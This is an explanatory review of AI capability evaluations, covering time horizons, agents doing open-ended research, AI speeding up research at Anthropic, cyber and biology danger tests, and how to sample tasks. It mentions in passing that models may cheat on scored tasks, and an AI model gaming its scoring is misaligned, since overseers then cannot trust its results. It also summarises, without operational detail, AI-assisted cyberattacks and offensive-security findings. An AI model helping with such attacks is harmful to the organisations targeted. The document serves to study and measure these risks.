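METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in its original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

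At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. In February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon it later corrected to about 12 hours. Growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months, so the new result is roughly on trend. This is only a loose check because the two figures come from different task suites.

METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Timing people on such work is very expensive. Having four people attempt each of 30 week-long tasks would take up to 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, and some attempts would fail.

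Estimating task times takes less effort than measuring them, but the estimates can be badly wrong. If they were all too high or all too low by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, a 40-hour horizon could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The 3.6-month doubling time is more trustworthy, unless the estimates for the new long tasks are wrong in a different direction from the times for the short ones.

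### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

One of the judgment tasks was designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Philosophy and AI research both require judging how well an argument supports its conclusion without an answer key. The models were presumably graded against human ratings, in which case a model would lose points for disagreeing with the raters, even for good reasons.

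Models seem to be improving at designing evaluations. METR describes newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, and with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps METR's bar for a competent design is lower than its bar for one it would use. Two verbal grades a year apart can't be turned into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

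Epoch AI got a similar result with its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the organization, and none met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore lead the benchmarks and still fall short of one research organization's standard for its staff, though a pass-or-fail standard doesn't show by how much.

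### Agents with a whole research question

AI agents have beaten human experts on several research tasks with a checkable answer, such as improving the training of a small language model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the agent has to decide what to try and what would count as an answer. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training.

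One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed from the kind a model was built for. Both were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments, and full web access.

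The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They considered the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow. But the literature reviews impressed them, and they noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and did the rest of the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the agent software that the researchers had to fix. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since 9 of the 11 who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

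The logs show where the projects went wrong. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after small, inconclusive experiments, and ended up with a weak negative result. An AI reviewer read their drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

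Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, a failure that did not involve judgment and that a program could have checked for instantly.

The length of the projects may be enough to explain the rejections. The authors had spent months on their questions. If each project would take a person 500 hours, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and a slope like Opus 4.6's would have an 18% chance of success on each, according to METR's curve. It would have about a two-in-three chance of failing both. With a horizon of 12 hours, the chance of failing both would be about 80%. The logs are better evidence than the rejections that judgment is a particular weakness, because they show that the agents completed the engineering but made poor research decisions within the same projects.

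There was also no human comparison over the same six days. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to one model, though two papers are a very small sample.

Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. For example, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak test, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Decisions also depend partly on luck. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

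A research project can be hard even if its result can be checked. For example, an agent asked to invent a better way of training models could measure whether each attempt worked, but it would still have to come up with a good method to try.

A typical benchmark task comes with a goal and a measure of success, and often with a good idea of where to look for a solution. Evaluators who sort tasks by whether a program can score them may therefore be partly sorting by how much of the thinking someone has already done.

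### How automatic scoring selects tasks

METR makes about 1,000 runs to test a model. Experts could not read that many research papers. Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two, because each review took days of expert time. Most tasks in a large suite therefore have to be ones that a program can score. Even program scoring takes some human work, because METR's reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated.

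A program that can score a model's answers on a test can also help train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. This method has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

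Tasks that are easy for evaluators to score are also the easiest for companies to train on. Even if no company trains on the test suite itself, practice on other checkable coding tasks can help models with the ones in the suite. A suite of easily scored tasks is therefore likely to contain too many of the tasks that models learn fastest.

Agents do worse on METR's messier tasks than the time humans take on them would predict. METR also reports that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. Both findings describe how well agents perform at a given time. The claim that agents also improve more slowly on work without a checkable answer is an inference based on thin evidence. Agents progressed equally on the messier and tidier halves of METR's original suite, but this can't settle the question because a program scored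 both halves.

The boundary between the two kinds of work could also move. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as human experts, although they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their scores to train models to do better research. The tests can't show whether the reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

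### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

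Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures progress on well-specified tasks. It is an inference that progress has also doubled in the rest of a researcher's work.

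Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published data also fit more than one interpretation. According to Mowshowitz, data from the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the Claude Mythos models and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but data from the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. That rate is within METR's interval but below the twofold rate in Anthropic's threshold.

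Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some of the speed-up may also have come from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, which make up a benchmark index. Better training could therefore raise the index faster than it raises the ability to do research.

Anthropic first told investors that it might soon meet its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged that it already had. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could conclude this without settling how well a benchmark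 index represents research as a whole.

### Can well-specified work speed up research by itself?

Cotra argues that AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities come from computing power and better methods, and only progress in methods has sped up. If methods accounted for half of earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds.

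Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × computing power). Tripling that rate with the same computing power requires nine times as much labor. Cotra gets a range of four- to ninefold after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up, then raises the estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find.

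If this is right, weak judgment has not prevented a very large speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but this agreement is weak support. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's survey of how its staff used a model, partly because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

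Cotra's estimate is also very sensitive to METR's, whose interval includes total speed-ups of both 1.3 times and 3 times. If methods supplied half of the earlier progress, the smaller speed-up requires about 2.6 times as much labor and the larger one requires 25 times as much, before any adjustment for harder ideas.

The case for judgment as the bottleneck starts from how researchers spend their time. Suppose AI speeds up all well-specified work by a factor k but leaves a share s of researchers' original working time unchanged. If they still have to do all of that remaining work, the overall speed-up is

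1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

| Share of time that AI doesn't speed up | Speed-up if other work is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

For a tenfold speed-up, AI would therefore have to speed up at least 90% of the original work. If choosing experiments and interpreting results took 30% of researchers' time and AI did not speed up those tasks, the overall speed-up could not exceed about 3.3 times, however fast coding became. A commenter on a note by Kwa about Anthropic's researchers similarly argues that if half the work in programming is something other than coding and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double output.

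The table probably makes judgment look more limiting than it is, because researchers can partly replace it with more experiments. Someone who can test ten ideas in the time that one used to take has less need to pick the best idea in advance. A commenter on Kwa's note describes something like this in product development, where a team finds good ideas about as often as before but can test more of them at lower cost. This works only if there is enough computing power for the tests and someone can tell which results are good. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments and still drew poor conclusions from them.

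Davidson thinks that METR's findings rule out the strictest view, that extra labor achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows at the same rate. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

Agents with weak research judgment are probably the main reason that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, so AI help with well-specified work seems to be enough for a substantial speed-up, at least for now. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI could fully automate it. A company therefore can't rule out dangerous acceleration just by showing that its models fail at open-ended research.

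How far the speed-up can go without better judgment depends largely on how much research needs that judgment. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much improves a known measure. Epoch AI has made a start by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments. Combined with records of how long researchers spend on each task, a list like this could replace the guesses in the table's first column.

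## Dangerous-capability tests in cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI speeding up a company's research, which happens only if the AI helps with much of the work. AI can do serious harm by succeeding at far less, because an attacker chooses what to attempt and may need only one method that works. Evaluators therefore need a different sample of tasks to test for danger than to test for automation.

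### One route or every step

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each of 20 tasks. If the tasks make up someone's job, the model can do about a tenth of the work. But if they are 20 ways of breaking into a company's network, the attacker needs only one to succeed. If the model tries each one once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

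Real routes are rarely independent. If all 20 rely on the same flaw, and the model can exploit it in one network in ten, the chance of at least one success stays at 10%. In an intermediate case, half of all networks are so well defended that no route works, and in the other half each route works 20% of the time. Each route still works 10% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20), about 49%. Trying the same route again usually helps less than trying a new one, because repeated runs of the same task mostly have the same outcome, at least on METR's suite.

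Some harms require every step in a series to succeed, and the arithmetic then works against the attacker.

| What the attacker needs | Average success rate | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 independent routes | 10% | 88% |
| Any one of 20 routes, half of networks well defended | 10% | 49% |
| Any one of 20 routes that rely on the same flaw | 10% | 10% |
| All of five steps, each at 90% | 90% | 59% |
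| All of five steps, four at 90% and one at 10% | 74% | 7% |

In the last row, the chance rises from 7% to 66% because the attacker can do the weak step without the model. A model's failure at one essential step is therefore reassuring only if the people likely to misuse it would also fail at that step.

The average success rate does not reveal the danger in any of these cases. Random sampling can also miss it. If a model always succeeds by one of 20 routes and always fails by the others, an evaluator who tests five routes at random will miss the dangerous one 75% of the time and report a score of zero. Human difficulty is only a limited guide to which routes to test, because the easiest route for a model may be one that experts find hard.

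### Contest problems ranked by first-solve time

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system to recover a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 problems from four such contests and ranked them by *first-solve time*, the time the first human team took to solve each problem. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

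The eight models' results followed this ranking closely. Between them, the models solved 73% of the problems with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none with longer times. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 problems.

The 11-minute cutoff was partly due to the setup. An agent could take only 15 actions per problem and could remember only the last three. When the researchers split the problems into smaller questions, GPT-4o solved a problem with a first-solve time of 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also given the smaller questions, along with three attempts and a different way of using the terminal, solved one whose first-solve time was just over two hours.

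First-solve time is also an odd measure of human time, because it is the fastest team's time. Peters (2025) used it, together with AI-assisted estimates, to calculate time horizons for offensive cybersecurity, and found that the best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. In a discussion of that work, Peters agreed with a commenter that first-solve times are too short to compare with an ordinary expert's time.

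To estimate the size of this effect, suppose 100 teams attempt a problem and their times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The fastest team will typically need about a sixth of the median team's time, so a problem first solved in 11 minutes would take an ordinary team about an hour. With 1,000 teams, the fastest would need only about a ninth of the median time, so the same problem would look easier in a bigger contest.

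The firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts on a 2026 study. The Decoder reports that the study put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, 30 times as long as Peters's figure from less than a year before. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, a 30-fold increase would take more than two years, so much of the difference probably comes from the methods, including the choice of whose time to count.

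First-solve time is still somewhat related to what models find hard. Liu and colleagues predicted human times for Cybench from models' results alone, and the predictions matched first-solve times with an R² of 0.45, compared with 0.81 on METR's tasks. They left out problems that no model had solved, which narrows the range of difficulty and probably lowers the R².

### How quickly the hard problems fell

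By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a subset of Cybench at the first attempt, according to Peters. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on the security firm's own hardest problems until mid-2025 and about 60% by late fall. If every model scores zero on a set of tasks, evaluators can't tell whether the models are getting closer to solving them, so they get no warning of such a rise.

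Some of the problems that AI solved had been very hard for people, even with AI help. In an earlier study by the research organization RAND, people using chatbots from August 2025 had up to eight hours to work on contest problems. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the benefit from AI was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same problems to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every problem in under an hour, for less than $20 in all, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but an attacker would benefit from both.

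Human solving time did not fully predict which problems AI left unsolved. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that cryptography problems were the first that AI could solve, because they consist mostly of text and code. Problems that involve attacking compiled programs remained hard for AI until agents could operate the necessary tools, and then AI improved on them faster than on any other type. At one contest, the top team solved 27 of 30 problems using AI. Of the other three, one came with about eight gigabytes of data, which the AI tools couldn't take in, one was a video game on a physical console, and one required the team to deceive the organizers in person. Talking to an organizer may take a person a few minutes, so a ranking by human time could put that problem among the easiest.

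Attackers have already used models that could not yet solve the hardest problems. Peters cites two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In one, a person with little skill used Claude to extort at least 17 organizations. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked roughly 30 targets, with AI carrying out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Peters measured a 6-minute horizon the same year these attacks happened. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reviewed a year of such cases at Anthropic and found patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk.

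### The UK's cyber task lengths

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber time horizons with its own task suite. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

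AISI can't determine by how much, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none is longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI lifted its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

Without that token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, so it suits a study of trends. It is less suitable for judging danger, since an attacker can pay for more tokens. AISI acknowledges that its figures understate what the models can do.

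AISI also describes time horizons as inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. It therefore also tests models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. The first range requires a 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the second range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

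Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that these two models differ. But if the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the two success rates would require 98.4% and 96.3% reliability on each step, a difference that a suite of short tasks could easily miss. This may be why AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on contest problems but significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

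The ranges had no active defenders, and the agents began with network access, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who can detect an attack and respond, although such tests cost more to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their own software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the two skills separately and reached different conclusions about them.

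Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models. According to Epoch AI, some of them were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the models. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench, for example.

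Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough, so it looked at flaws recorded in real software. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the effort to find flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding.

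The clearest test was curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. This is good evidence that earlier tools worked well on curl, but testing on a library with few flaws left can't show how much better a new model would be on ordinary code. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that the main benefits may be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

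A single scale of cyber ability would hide this difference, which matters because an attack requires both skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds a usable flaw in 80% of programs and can exploit 10% of the flaws it finds, so it can attack 8% of programs. Raising the first figure to 95% or the second to 25% would add the same 7.5 points to the average of the two scores, but the first change would increase the share of programs it can attack to only 9.5%, while the second would increase it to 20%.

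The two skills also matter differently to defenders, who mainly need to find a program's flaws, although a working exploit helps confirm that a flaw is real. An evaluator who reported only Epoch AI's combined index would be reporting mostly on exploitation, since most of the index's benchmarks measure that skill.

### Virology questions that experts find hard

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, consists of questions about practical laboratory problems in virology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties.

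The experts averaged only about 22%, partly because an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true statements from a list of 4 to 10. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get 0.75^5, or 24%, of such questions right. The experts could therefore have known a good deal about most questions despite their low scores. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resources except AI or colleagues.

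Zhang and colleagues also gave the test to novices. Those with AI scored 28%, higher than the experts, and those with only the internet scored 5%, about what guessing would achieve on a question with four statements. Only ten people took the study's written tests, some with AI and some without, so the scores are uncertain. AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

In the same study, AI gave novices no measurable benefit on one long task. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that AI would have helped most with finding it.

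The virology test measures whether a person or model can give good advice about an experiment. Questions that experts find hard were useful when models did badly on them, because a model that lacked the knowledge could hardly pass it on to a user. A high score is harder to interpret, because the user also has to ask the right questions, recognize wrong answers and carry out the experiment by hand.

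### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on steps in a procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses. Staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

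The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

These numbers are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

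Results for the separate tasks were more favorable to AI. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

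A trial that measures only whether participants succeed at every task can miss a benefit of this kind. Suppose AI raised success at cell culture from 55% to 69%, as observed, and 10% of participants in both groups succeeded at both of the other core tasks. Overall success would rise only from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

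The trial also showed that experts can badly misjudge what novices will find hard. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn by watching someone else, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Other tasks were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. In molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, models often gave participants incorrect information. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

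### Why neither result settles the risk from later models

The two biology results are compatible, because a model can know more than most virologists about a failed experiment and still be of limited use to a beginner who doesn't notice what has gone wrong. In the trial, 40% of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image to a model.

One of the trial's authors writes in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate the real effect. The trial may have underestimated it if participants were slow to learn how to use the models, or if other people build tools that make the same models more useful. It may have overestimated it because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which spared participants some of the difficulties of a real attempt. Hong and colleagues say that their results may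 not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The trial also covered only one kind of danger, a novice gaining basic laboratory skills. It didn't test whether AI helps a team of experts do something new, and according to the METR post, trials of that question would probably be much harder to run. Even for novices, the average effect doesn't fully capture the risk. A few people in each group completed the core tasks, and the risk depends heavily on how many such people there are and how much AI helps them.

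Four frontier models came out during the trial, and participants could use the newest ones only for its last days or weeks. An old null result may no longer hold. On RAND's contest problems, AI help made no significant difference to people in 2025, but an agent solved all the problems in 2026. Laboratory work may change more slowly because an agent can't do it by typing commands, but the mid-2025 trial can't show how much more slowly. The METR post suggests running trials about every six months to check what the faster benchmark tests seem to show. The mid-2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark.

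A larger effect in a later trial would not mean an equally large increase in danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely.

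## Ways to choose tasks when the two rankings differ

Testing for danger requires looking for the routes most likely to work for an attacker. Most other evaluations are meant to measure how much of some kind of work a model can do, or to find which of several models is best. Measuring how much a model can do requires tasks in the same proportions as the real work, including the many that every model solves, while ranking models requires tasks that some of them fail.

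### Estimating how much work a model can do

The evaluator first divides the population of work into groups called strata. After drawing tasks at random from each stratum and running the model on them, the evaluator adds up the results:

estimate = Σ (share of stratum × success in stratum)

The shares come from the population, even if the test has different proportions. Model A at the invented firm solves 90% of one half of the work and 20% of the other, so its estimate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%.

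With a budget of 100 tasks, the simplest plan is proportional allocation, which here means 50 tasks from each stratum. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, instead divides the tasks in proportion to each stratum's share times the standard deviation of its results. For results that are either success or failure, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. That is 0.3 for the first stratum and 0.4 for the second, so the products are 0.15 and 0.20, and the strata get 43 and 57 tasks. The standard error is

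√(0.5² × 0.09 / 43 + 0.5² × 0.16 / 57) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

| How the evaluator picks 100 tasks | Tasks from the 90% stratum | Tasks from the 20% stratum | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, plain average | about 50 | about 50 | 5.0 points |
| Proportional allocation | 50 | 50 | 3.5 points |
| Neyman allocation | 43 | 57 | 3.5 points |
| Unbalanced suite, reweighted | 80 | 20 | 4.8 points |
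| Neyman allocation from a bad guess | 10 | 90 | 5.2 points |

A simple random sample would need about 200 tasks to match the 3.5 points, because it might by chance contain 58 tasks of one kind and 42 of the other in every 100. Fixing the numbers in advance removes that source of error. An evaluator who has already drawn a random sample can get most of the same benefit by sorting the tasks into strata and applying the formula.

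Nearly all the gain comes from having strata. Changing the split from 50 and 50 to 43 and 57 lowers the standard error by less than 0.05 points. Neyman allocation can also backfire, as in the last row, where the evaluator wrongly expected the model to solve 99.8% of the first stratum and so took only ten tasks from it. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with real image classifiers and recommends proportional allocation as the default. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes learning the standard deviations during the evaluation, so that early results determine where the next tasks come from.

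Cost can be a better reason for sampling unequal numbers of tasks from the strata. In the textbook version of Neyman's rule, the evaluator also divides by the square root of the cost per task, so a stratum whose tasks cost four times as much to run gets half as many as it otherwise would.

### Finding strata that predict success

Strata improve an estimate only if the model's success rate differs between them. At the invented firm, Model A solves 55% of tickets in each size group (small, medium and large), so dividing the tickets by size would leave the standard error at 5.0 points. Evaluators therefore need to check that human difficulty predicts the model's success before using it to define strata.

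Fogliato and colleagues show that an evaluator who can predict well whether the model will succeed on each item needs to group items only by that prediction. They sorted images into ten strata by a classifier's confidence in its answers, or by a stronger classifier's. On one standard set of photographs, this made the estimate as precise as one from a random sample about ten times as large. On another set it didn't help, because the classifier was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

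Agents on long tasks don't come with such a score, so an evaluator would have to build one. One way is to run a few models on a random pilot sample of the real work and record task features that might affect success, such as the kind of work, whether a program can check the result, and whether the request leaves out something a colleague would know. The evaluator can then fit a formula that predicts success from these features and test it on projects left out of the fit, preferably with a model that was also left out. Tasks with similar predicted success go into the same stratum.

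The features must be available for every task in the population before anyone does the work. For software tickets, that rules out details of the human fix, which were Al-Haque and Johnson's best predictors. Features of the repository did almost as well and are available in advance.

The formula also needs at least a few tasks from every stratum, and existing benchmarks often have none for some strata. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labor market, and found that agent development centers on programming while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. Reweighting can't make up for missing tasks. If a model solves 80% of the tasks in strata that make up 70% of the work, and nobody has tested it on the other 30%, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

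### Ranking models

To tell two models apart, an evaluator needs tasks on which their results are likely to differ. In the Rasch model, the information a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred tasks that the model solves half the time give a standard error of 0.2 units, while a hundred that it solves 99% of the time give about 1 unit. One task that the model solves half the time therefore provides about as much information as 25 of the very easy ones.

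A set of tasks chosen this way can't show how much work a model can do. In the invented example below, two models differ in ability by 0.85 Rasch units.

| Tasks | Share of the work | Model C solves | Model D solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 98% |
| Medium | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| All | 100% | 68% | 75% |

An evaluator who used only the medium tasks would rank the models correctly and with few tasks. But Model C would score 50% when it can do 68% of the work, and the gap between the models would look like 20 points instead of 7. To convert the estimated abilities into shares of work, the evaluator would need to know the difficulty of a representative sample of the work, which choosing tasks near even odds was supposed to make unnecessary.

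The information formula doesn't determine how much each kind of task should count when the models' ranking depends on the mix of tasks, as it does for the invented firm's two models.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Since p depends on the model, a task that one model solves half the time may be trivial for another. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each model different questions, as some computerized exams do for students. They first fitted an IRT model to the results of 102 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and a number, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The information in a question is a²p(1 − p). After each answer, the method re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question with the most information.

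Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six language models at many points during training. They measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten random questions scored by accuracy, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random questions with IRT reduced the error to 14.1, and choosing questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, adaptive testing had only a small advantage, with an error of 8.3 places against 9.1. Because it helps most when there are few questions, adaptive testing is most useful when each run is expensive, as with long agent tasks, although the researchers tested it only on short questions.

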